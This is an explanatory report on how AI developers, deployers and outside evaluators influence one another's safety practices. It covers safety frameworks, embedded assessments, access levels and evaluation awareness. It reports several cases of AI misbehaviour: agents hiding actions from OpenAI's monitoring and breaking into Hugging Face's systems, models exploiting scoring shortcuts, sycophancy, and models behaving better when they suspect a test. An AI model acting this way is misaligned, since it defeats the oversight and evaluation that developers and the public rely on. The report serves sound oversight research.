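# How AI developers, deployers and evaluators shape one another's safety practices

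## Who the three parties are and what each needs from the others

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many more businesses and public agencies use those models, and a few outside bodies test them. All three groups affect how safe the models are, and each influences what the others do. For example, a test result can delay a release, and a large customer can insist on a safeguard. Law has played a modest part so far. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an overview from autumn 2026, no statute yet requires developers to submit their models to outside testing, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

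### The three roles

A developer trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, counts a system as frontier for as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It also treats a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model it did not train from scratch, for example by training it further.

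A deployer is a company or agency that uses or builds on a model someone else trained. Bain & Company, a management consultancy, has rolled out Claude to its 19,000 employees, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). Accenture, another consultancy, installs AI systems for its clients, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Developers also deploy their own models, but the deployers discussed here rely on models whose training they did not see.

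An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how much AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. The British government has its own evaluator, the AI Security Institute. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the institute, describes its purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

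One organisation can hold two roles. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, has its own models, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), and also offers Anthropic's models to business customers. Accenture is a consulting firm that also does evaluation. In September 2026 it agreed to carry out embedded assessments at Anthropic, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage for this work. That knowledge may well help, but Accenture also earns money from helping companies adopt Claude, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

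Developers sometimes evaluate each other's models, too. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025. Anthropic's reason for comparing findings was that no single research team could think of all the useful test scenarios.

### Who depends on whom

Each party has something that the other two cannot easily get elsewhere.

| Who needs it | From whom | What it needs | What the other side can withhold |
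|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Deployer | Revenue; reports of how the model fails in real work | Its custom, by moving to a rival's model; its records of failures and misuse |
| Developer | Evaluator | Specialist knowledge, for example in biology; an endorsement that outsiders believe | Its time and its name; a favourable conclusion |
| Deployer | Developer | A working model; warning of its weaknesses and of changes to it | The most capable version; test results; details of incidents |
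| Deployer | Evaluator | A judgement of the model that it lacks the staff to make; evidence that it took reasonable care | Findings that the evaluator has agreed to keep confidential |
| Evaluator | Developer | Unreleased models, internal documents, conversations with staff, time; in some cases payment or free computing | Any of these |
| Evaluator | Deployer | Facts about real use; customers who ask for independent testing | Usage data and incident reports; its insistence on an outside test before it buys |

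Evaluators depend on developers more than developers depend on them. Anyone can test a product that is already on sale, but only the developer can give access to a model it has not released. In the list of past evaluations that accompanies *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. It labels its work on DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, "no company involvement". The developer keeps a good deal of control even in a partnership. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which employees the team meets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

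A developer cannot establish its credibility alone. Brundage and colleagues note that a company's statements about itself draw on inside knowledge but lack the weight of a judgement from someone with no stake in the answer. Still, a developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can usually approach another, so a refusal probably does it little harm unless customers or governments care which evaluator did the work.

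### The information problem

The developer knows most about the model because it holds the training data, the results of internal tests and the versions that never reach the public. Outsiders see what it chooses to show them, and it can have good reasons for holding back. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, using internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. His reasons included commercial sensitivity and the danger of giving other companies a roadmap for going faster. The roadmap concern is serious, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing the missing passages.

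The deployer knows the most about how the model is used. Its staff know what data they feed the model, which other systems it can operate, whether a person checks the output and how often the output is wrong. Very little of this becomes public. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose, found that 32 of the top 100 publicly acknowledged no AI risks, and it estimates the share among the top 1,000 at 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). A company may manage risks that it never mentions, but investors and the public cannot tell it from a company that has not considered them.

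Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Experts judged such developers to be among those most responsible for dealing with misalignment.

Brundage and colleagues argue that this ignorance distorts the market through adverse selection. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careless developer can make the same claims at lower cost, and buyers have no reason to pay more for the careful developer's product. Over time the careful developer loses customers or cuts its safety spending. An evaluator whom buyers trust could prevent this by showing them which developers are careful, which is the main economic argument for having evaluators.

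Evaluators need both the system and the background information that explains it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how this need conflicts with a developer's wish to protect its property. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that gets hold of them can train its model on them, and the score then means little.

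Even the developer, who knows the most about a model, does not fully know how it will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Deployers run into cases that the tests did not cover, and the developer may not learn of them unless deployers report them.

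### Frameworks, tests and system cards

Developers have addressed part of this problem with voluntary policies and publications. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, the procedure typically has two stages. The company's own staff first test whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum says this decision depends partly on the setting in which people will use the model. Developers know less about that setting than about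 any other part of the assessment.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its release. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models for such tests since GPT-4, and it arranged external tests of GPT-5 in areas including offensive hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. These tests can change what a developer ships. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers addressed before release.

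However, evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although by the evaluators' own standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the more basic objection that some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before an outsider sees the final version.

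A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. Most frontier developers publish a document like this, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). It is the main public record of how a company applied its framework, but the developer writes it, and NPR found that it can give little detail on how the testers reached their results. Developers also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* classes 68% of the 519 evaluations in 75 system cards as internal.

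### How one party changes another

The parties influence one another's safety practices in several ways. The simplest is imitation, in which a company adopts what a rival has done or promised. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would offer similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Published findings also influence developers by identifying flaws to fix and giving everyone else a reason to ask whether the developer has fixed them.

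Contracts create enforceable duties between the parties. Developers' usage policies set out what deployers may do with a model, and their agreements with evaluators settle who sees what and who may publish it. Developers can also influence evaluators they don't pay. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Customers and governments can put pressure on developers by making an independent audit a condition of sale.

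Any of the three parties can set standards. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for their work and addresses conflicts of interest. OpenAI has published its own expectations of evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) identifies four areas and seven principles in them, including time for the developer to fix problems before publication.

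### Telling influence from a common cause

One party has influenced another if the second would have acted later, less fully or not at all without the first. The usual difficulty in showing this is that both may have responded to the same cause. When a serious incident makes the news, for example, every developer, customer and evaluator hears of it within days, and several may tighten their practices independently.

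The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, November 2026) counts a company as having responded to an evaluator's finding only if the company publicly documents a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributes it to the finding. Of 179 findings of significant risk, 154 had no such response. A company that fixes a flaw quietly fails this test, so the count overstates neglect by an unknown amount. The test can also understate neglect, because a company decides for itself whom to credit.

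OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors show how hard it is to tell what led a developer to act. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Altman made his promise, and at the end of that month OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with independent evaluators. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise, which had been the stronger commitment, and wrote that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes the opposite, that OpenAI had admitted to acting under political pressure.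 But in the words ITPro quotes, OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the Accord, which fits either account.

Imitation of Anthropic's September pledge cannot explain why OpenAI first let evaluators in, because the pledge came a month after METR and Redwood Research finished a pilot on-site review at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. Imitation may explain why OpenAI went on to promise more. METR's study of Anthropic appeared in November, after the pledge, but McCandlish said that work on the study had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it.

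A change that closely matches a finding is often better evidence of influence than the order of events. In the summer pilot, the reviewers found, among other flaws, that AI agents could hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers very probably changed what OpenAI did, because general alarm about Hugging Face could have led the company to spend more on monitoring but is unlikely on its own to have led it to patch a flaw it did not know about. Whether the patches work is less certain, because METR and Redwood had not verified them.

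Comparing companies would also help show whether an evaluator's report led a developer to make a change. If another developer had the same news but no report and made the same change, the report was probably not decisive. Clean comparisons are rare because there are so few frontier developers and they all watch one another. A narrow technical fix can match an evaluator's finding closely enough to settle the question, but when several companies make a broad promise within weeks, the only evidence is often the dates and the companies' own explanations.

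## How safety practices spread from one developer to another

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a practice spreading among developers. One company had a framework in September 2023, and twelve had one by March 2025. The companies publish their frameworks, so anyone can compare the wording for signs of borrowing.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*. The idea owed a great deal to METR, then called ARC Evals. METR had been discussing such policies with several organisations, and it made the case for them in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023.

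METR proposed that a developer should decide in advance which dangerous capabilities it could handle with its existing protections, and which test results would require it to stop. For example, a developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft before building a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and reliable monitoring and restrictions before letting anyone use it. Because development would halt only if the tests found something dangerous, METR hoped the proposal would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. METR thought more than one developer could realistically adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

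OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only four companies had done so by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). METR counted twelve by March 2025 and the same twelve in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. By December, twenty companies had signed the commitments, and IBM and Samsung, which METR left out of its count, had published similar documents.

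METR, an outside evaluator, helped invent the practice of writing these frameworks and still helps companies adopt it. Its *Published company policies* indexes the frameworks, with example drafts and an offer of help to companies considering one. METR also publishes the main comparison of them.

### What the companies copied

In 2024 METR identified nine elements that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checked the nine newer frameworks for the same elements, and the December 2025 edition repeated the check after several companies had revised their frameworks.

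| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 | None |
| Security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 | 11 | None |
| Safeguards on use of the model | 11 | 12 | Cohere in |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 | 9 | xAI in |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia in |
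| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 | None |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Meta in, xAI out |
| Accountability, through internal or outside oversight | 10 | 12 | xAI and Nvidia in |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | 12 | None |

The outline clearly spread, but some parts spread further than others. Of the nine later companies, eight had promised by March 2025 to protect their model weights, but only four had stated conditions for halting development, which could be the most expensive promise on the list. Because METR drew its checklist from the three earliest frameworks, it measures how closely the later ones resemble those three and would miss anything the later ones share only with each other.

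Some of the wording looks borrowed too. OpenAI's trial framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft's uses the same four grades, and Meta's uses moderate, high and critical. A model reaches one of Anthropic's weapons thresholds if it can give real help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft also has a threshold for help to someone with a "STEM education". However, specialists have long rated software flaws from low to critical, so Microsoft and OpenAI may both have taken the scale from computer security.

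The companies disagreed more about which dangers belong in a framework. Most cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. During 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Neither company seems to have been following the other.

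### Pressure, imitation and professional norms

*Technohybridism* (2026) summarises a 1983 proposal by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell that organisations come to resemble one another in three ways. Organisations conform to rules, or to the wishes of someone they depend on, when they face coercive pressure. They imitate others when they are uncertain. They also absorb the same ideas about good work when their staff belong to the same profession.

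Pressure explains the timing of the later frameworks well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. METR's twelve were all public by March, so the companies that announced theirs in 2025 must have acted within about three months of one another, around the Paris deadline. The pressure was mild, because the commitments were voluntary and several signatories published nothing that METR counted. Pressure explains the first three frameworks less well, because they came before Seoul. But governments were already interested by then, and Alaga and colleagues mention a review of company statements on the subject around the British government's 2023 AI summit.

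*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that deciding how much risk to tolerate and how to measure it may require methods that don't exist yet. This difficulty also gave companies good reason to start from a rival's framework. But the Seoul commitments list elements that a framework should contain, so two companies could have produced similar documents by following those commitments.

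If companies copied one another's frameworks, they did not do so very thoroughly. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, and a company outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of them. On governance, which covers who inside the company is responsible for what, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. If companies had taken the best available text on every point, their scores would have been much closer. They more probably took the outline and wrote the rest to suit themselves. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may face less outside pressure to be thorough.

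Professional norms best explain where the idea of safety frameworks came from. METR had no power over Anthropic or OpenAI, but its staff worked on the same problems as the companies' safety researchers and had a detailed proposal. Other specialists have since added to the shared guidance. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, summarised for the British institute what companies, governments and researchers thought a good framework should contain. A company drafting its first framework in early 2025 could therefore learn from Anthropic's example through this guidance, without reading Anthropic's document.

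On this evidence, a professional community probably produced the first frameworks, and the Seoul deadline probably prompted most of the later ones. Imitation probably affected the wording more than the decision to publish. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), a study of how financial firms manage AI risk, found a similar mixture of causes. Regulatory pressure explained much of the resemblance between firms but not all of it, and the firms still differed in the details of how they applied the same processes.

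### The Frontier Model Forum and staff moves

Six of the twelve companies with frameworks belong to the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed them at a subcommittee hearing in June. The Forum spreads practices both publicly and confidentially.

The Frontier Model Forum spreads practices publicly through written advice. Its staff interview safety specialists from the member companies, hold workshops with them and write up what they have in common. Its *Issue Brief* on early best practices, for example, advises companies to test the finished product as well as the underlying model, and to publish some test questions while keeping others secret. The Forum also issued a brief on thresholds for safety frameworks on 7 February 2025, when several companies must have been finishing their frameworks for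 the Paris summit.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share safety information confidentially under an agreement they all signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information the agreement covers: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary and was at first limited to members.

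It is hard to judge from outside how much this has changed. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. It gave no figures and no example of a safeguard that one company changed because of another's warning. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether a member faces any consequences for keeping a serious problem to itself. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers. In May 2026 it was still calling for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage companies to share (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

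Employees also carry practices with them when they change jobs. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. METR predicted in 2023 that the people who had run the first policies would become valuable to anyone setting wider rules, partly because regulators could hire them. The effect of such moves on frameworks is hard to trace because the published text doesn't show whether an idea came from a new employee's experience or from something the staff had read.

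### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, which is the closest documented contact between two developers. Both relaxed some of the filters that normally surround their models so that the tests could run. To reduce the chance of misunderstandings, they exchanged results before publishing on 27 August.

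*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. Its researchers used a version of Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, and another copy of Claude to score them. The reasoning model o3, which works through a problem before answering, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help with plainly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with the user. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to a severe form, encouraging a user's apparent delusions.

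OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced false statements but made the models less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and were wrong more often.

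The exercise gave each company an outside check for problems it might have missed, but there is little evidence that it changed a model. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched before the reports came out, and did not attribute any of them to Anthropic's tests. The tests probably spread between developers more than the fixes did. Bowman and colleagues said that the work had helped Anthropic improve its tools, and Anthropic was preparing several of them for release to other developers. OpenAI found some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios useful because they went beyond what it tested itself. Both companies were examining models already on sale, so neither had to decide whether to delay a release because of a rival's result.

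### A promise matched within days

Embedded evaluation spread much faster than frameworks, at least as a promise. Altman matched Amodei's pledge of 12 September 2026 within days, and by 16 September their two companies and Google were considering a joint body to set safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026). On 28 September, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the body was modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. People familiar with the plan told The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight.

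Altman could copy the promise so quickly because doing so took only one public statement. Adopting the practice requires a company to choose evaluators, agree terms with them, give them access to its systems and let them question its staff. OpenAI had already tried this in its summer pilot. The terms that both companies agreed with evaluators after the pledges matter more than the pledges.

The broader commitment that followed was weaker. In November ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow "some independent testing". A company could meet that commitment without giving an evaluator access. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the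 declaration.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies also kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Yet weight security is one of the most widely copied promises in METR's table, made by eleven of the twelve companies. The study shows that many companies can make the same promise without many of them keeping it, but it covered older commitments, so it doesn't prove that companies are neglecting their frameworks.

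### Changes that developers do not announce

A framework can also change after other companies have copied it. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often developers tell readers about such changes. He collected every version he could retrieve of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions. He recorded 710 individual commitments and noted whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covered, how binding it was or what would trigger it.

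For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. If the account identified the change and its direction, the change was announced. If it mentioned only the general subject, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. He calculated two rates:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
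- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Companies published accounts of their revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. These eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both kinds, was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30%. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no such account.

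Some of the unannounced changes were substantial. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised in its trial framework to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The next version left outside testing to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this in its list of twelve changes.

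Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes, though a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one. Companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings on the strict measure, and 33% and 30% on the lenient one. They were therefore vaguer about weakenings than about strengthenings, but hardly more likely to leave them out altogether.

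The numbers depend a good deal on judgement. Claude models did much of the initial coding and all of the independent checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Agreement was high on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but lower on whether the company had announced it. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. The safest conclusion is that a company's own summary often isn't enough for a reader to find the particular commitments that changed.

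Studies that count published policies can miss changes that weaken them. METR's table shows no change for OpenAI or Google DeepMind between March and December 2025, because each had all nine of its elements in both months. They issued new versions of their policies in between. Zhu classed 30 of the 32 material changes to OpenAI's existing commitments as weakenings, and 17 of the 23 to Google DeepMind's. If a developer removes the number from a threshold, METR's table still counts the threshold.

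An increase in the count may also not mean that a company added anything to its policy. METR credited Cohere and Nvidia with additional elements in December, but neither is among the seven companies for which Zhu found more than one labelled version. METR may have read the same text differently, or the companies may have replaced a file without giving it a new version number, as Zhu found developers had done nine times. METR's December table also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since replaced it with version 3.0, which drops the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

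Looser terms may spread between developers as safeguards do. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might continue past its limits if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk, provided it told its employees, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. The second version of OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows it to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The clauses are similar, but both companies faced the same rivals and could have reached the same idea separately.

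Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their frameworks and say whether it tightens or loosens them, and that researchers state which version they scored and score again after each revision. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Without such a record, an evaluator who checks a company against its current framework will hold it to the weaker version of any commitment it has quietly loosened.

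## What evaluators find and what developers do with it

Before an outside evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator decide what question to ask, which version of the model to test, how much of it the evaluator may see and how long the work will take. After the tests, the evaluator shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to fix, and some account of the work appears in the system card. Developers make the final decision on most of these matters, and their choices can change the results for the same model.

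### The question and the model version

Developers usually choose what outside evaluators examine because they issue the invitation. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum lets developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. For GPT-5, OpenAI divided the risks among nine outside groups, according to an indicator compiled in November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. This lets specialists work on what they know best, but no one may examine a danger that falls between two groups' subjects.

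The two sides also need to agree on what the test is meant to show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three aims: finding out the most a model can do, checking whether safeguards hold, and comparing models. The aim determines the right harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the chance to retry. A fair comparison needs the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for every model. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator should use whatever harness suits that model best. Readers who take a score from a comparison as the model's limit will probably underestimate the model.

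A developer can give evaluators a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, or the version it intends to release. Testing an early copy leaves more time to fix problems, but the findings may not hold for the finished model. The Future of Life Institute recorded that the British institute tested an early copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Anthropic then tried to reproduce outsiders' findings on both the early copies and the final model. OpenAI gave evaluators both early checkpoints and final candidates of GPT-5. xAI reported that it released the same version that its last round of safety tests covered.

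Evaluators can test a model before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

### Access levels

Developers also decide how much of a model evaluators can access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a vocabulary for this, which distinguishes access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing.

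With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data and see some of its workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. Charnock and colleagues combine these types of access with different amounts of information to define three access levels.

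| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and yes-or-no statements about internal tests | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as internal testing methods and error rates of safety filters | A release with a significant jump in ability |
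| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of training data | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code names these standards but does not explain what an evaluator should get under each.

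Limited access can cause false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, although a model with millions of users would produce it regularly. With grey-box access, the evaluator could read off the probability of that answer. Safety filters cause a similar problem, because an evaluator who can't switch them off may be unable to tell whether the model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it. Further training helps because it can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden.

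Evaluators can also overestimate a model's abilities, which is a false positive. OpenAI gives the example of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator without time to read the model's work would have reported the higher figure.

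Information from the developer can reduce both kinds of error. When METR tested GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But Charnock and colleagues caution that evaluators often cannot verify what developers tell them.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone might use a model's word probabilities to work out parts of its design, and that an evaluator who works for several companies could carry knowledge between them. Supervising the work also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's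 own servers. That seems reasonable for most of AL2, but nobody has yet measured how many errors each level prevents. The paper's boundaries between levels come from earlier research and discussions with experts, so the levels are better for describing access than for predicting an evaluation's accuracy.

### When a model notices the test

Some models can tell a test from real use and behave better during the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests can therefore no longer give strong evidence about deception.

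The best evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning could disturb its behaviour in other ways, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary use, but both changes went in the expected direction. An evaluator with black-box access could not have run the experiment, because it required editing the model's reasoning.

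Reading a model's reasoning can reveal grounds for doubting a reassuring score, as Apollo's later work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge, which gave it a motive to do badly on purpose. It answered correctly anyway. But according to OpenAI, in 52% of these samples and none of the comparison samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test.

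A model can also notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore asks for three things:

- as a minimum, unedited reasoning, further training, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations
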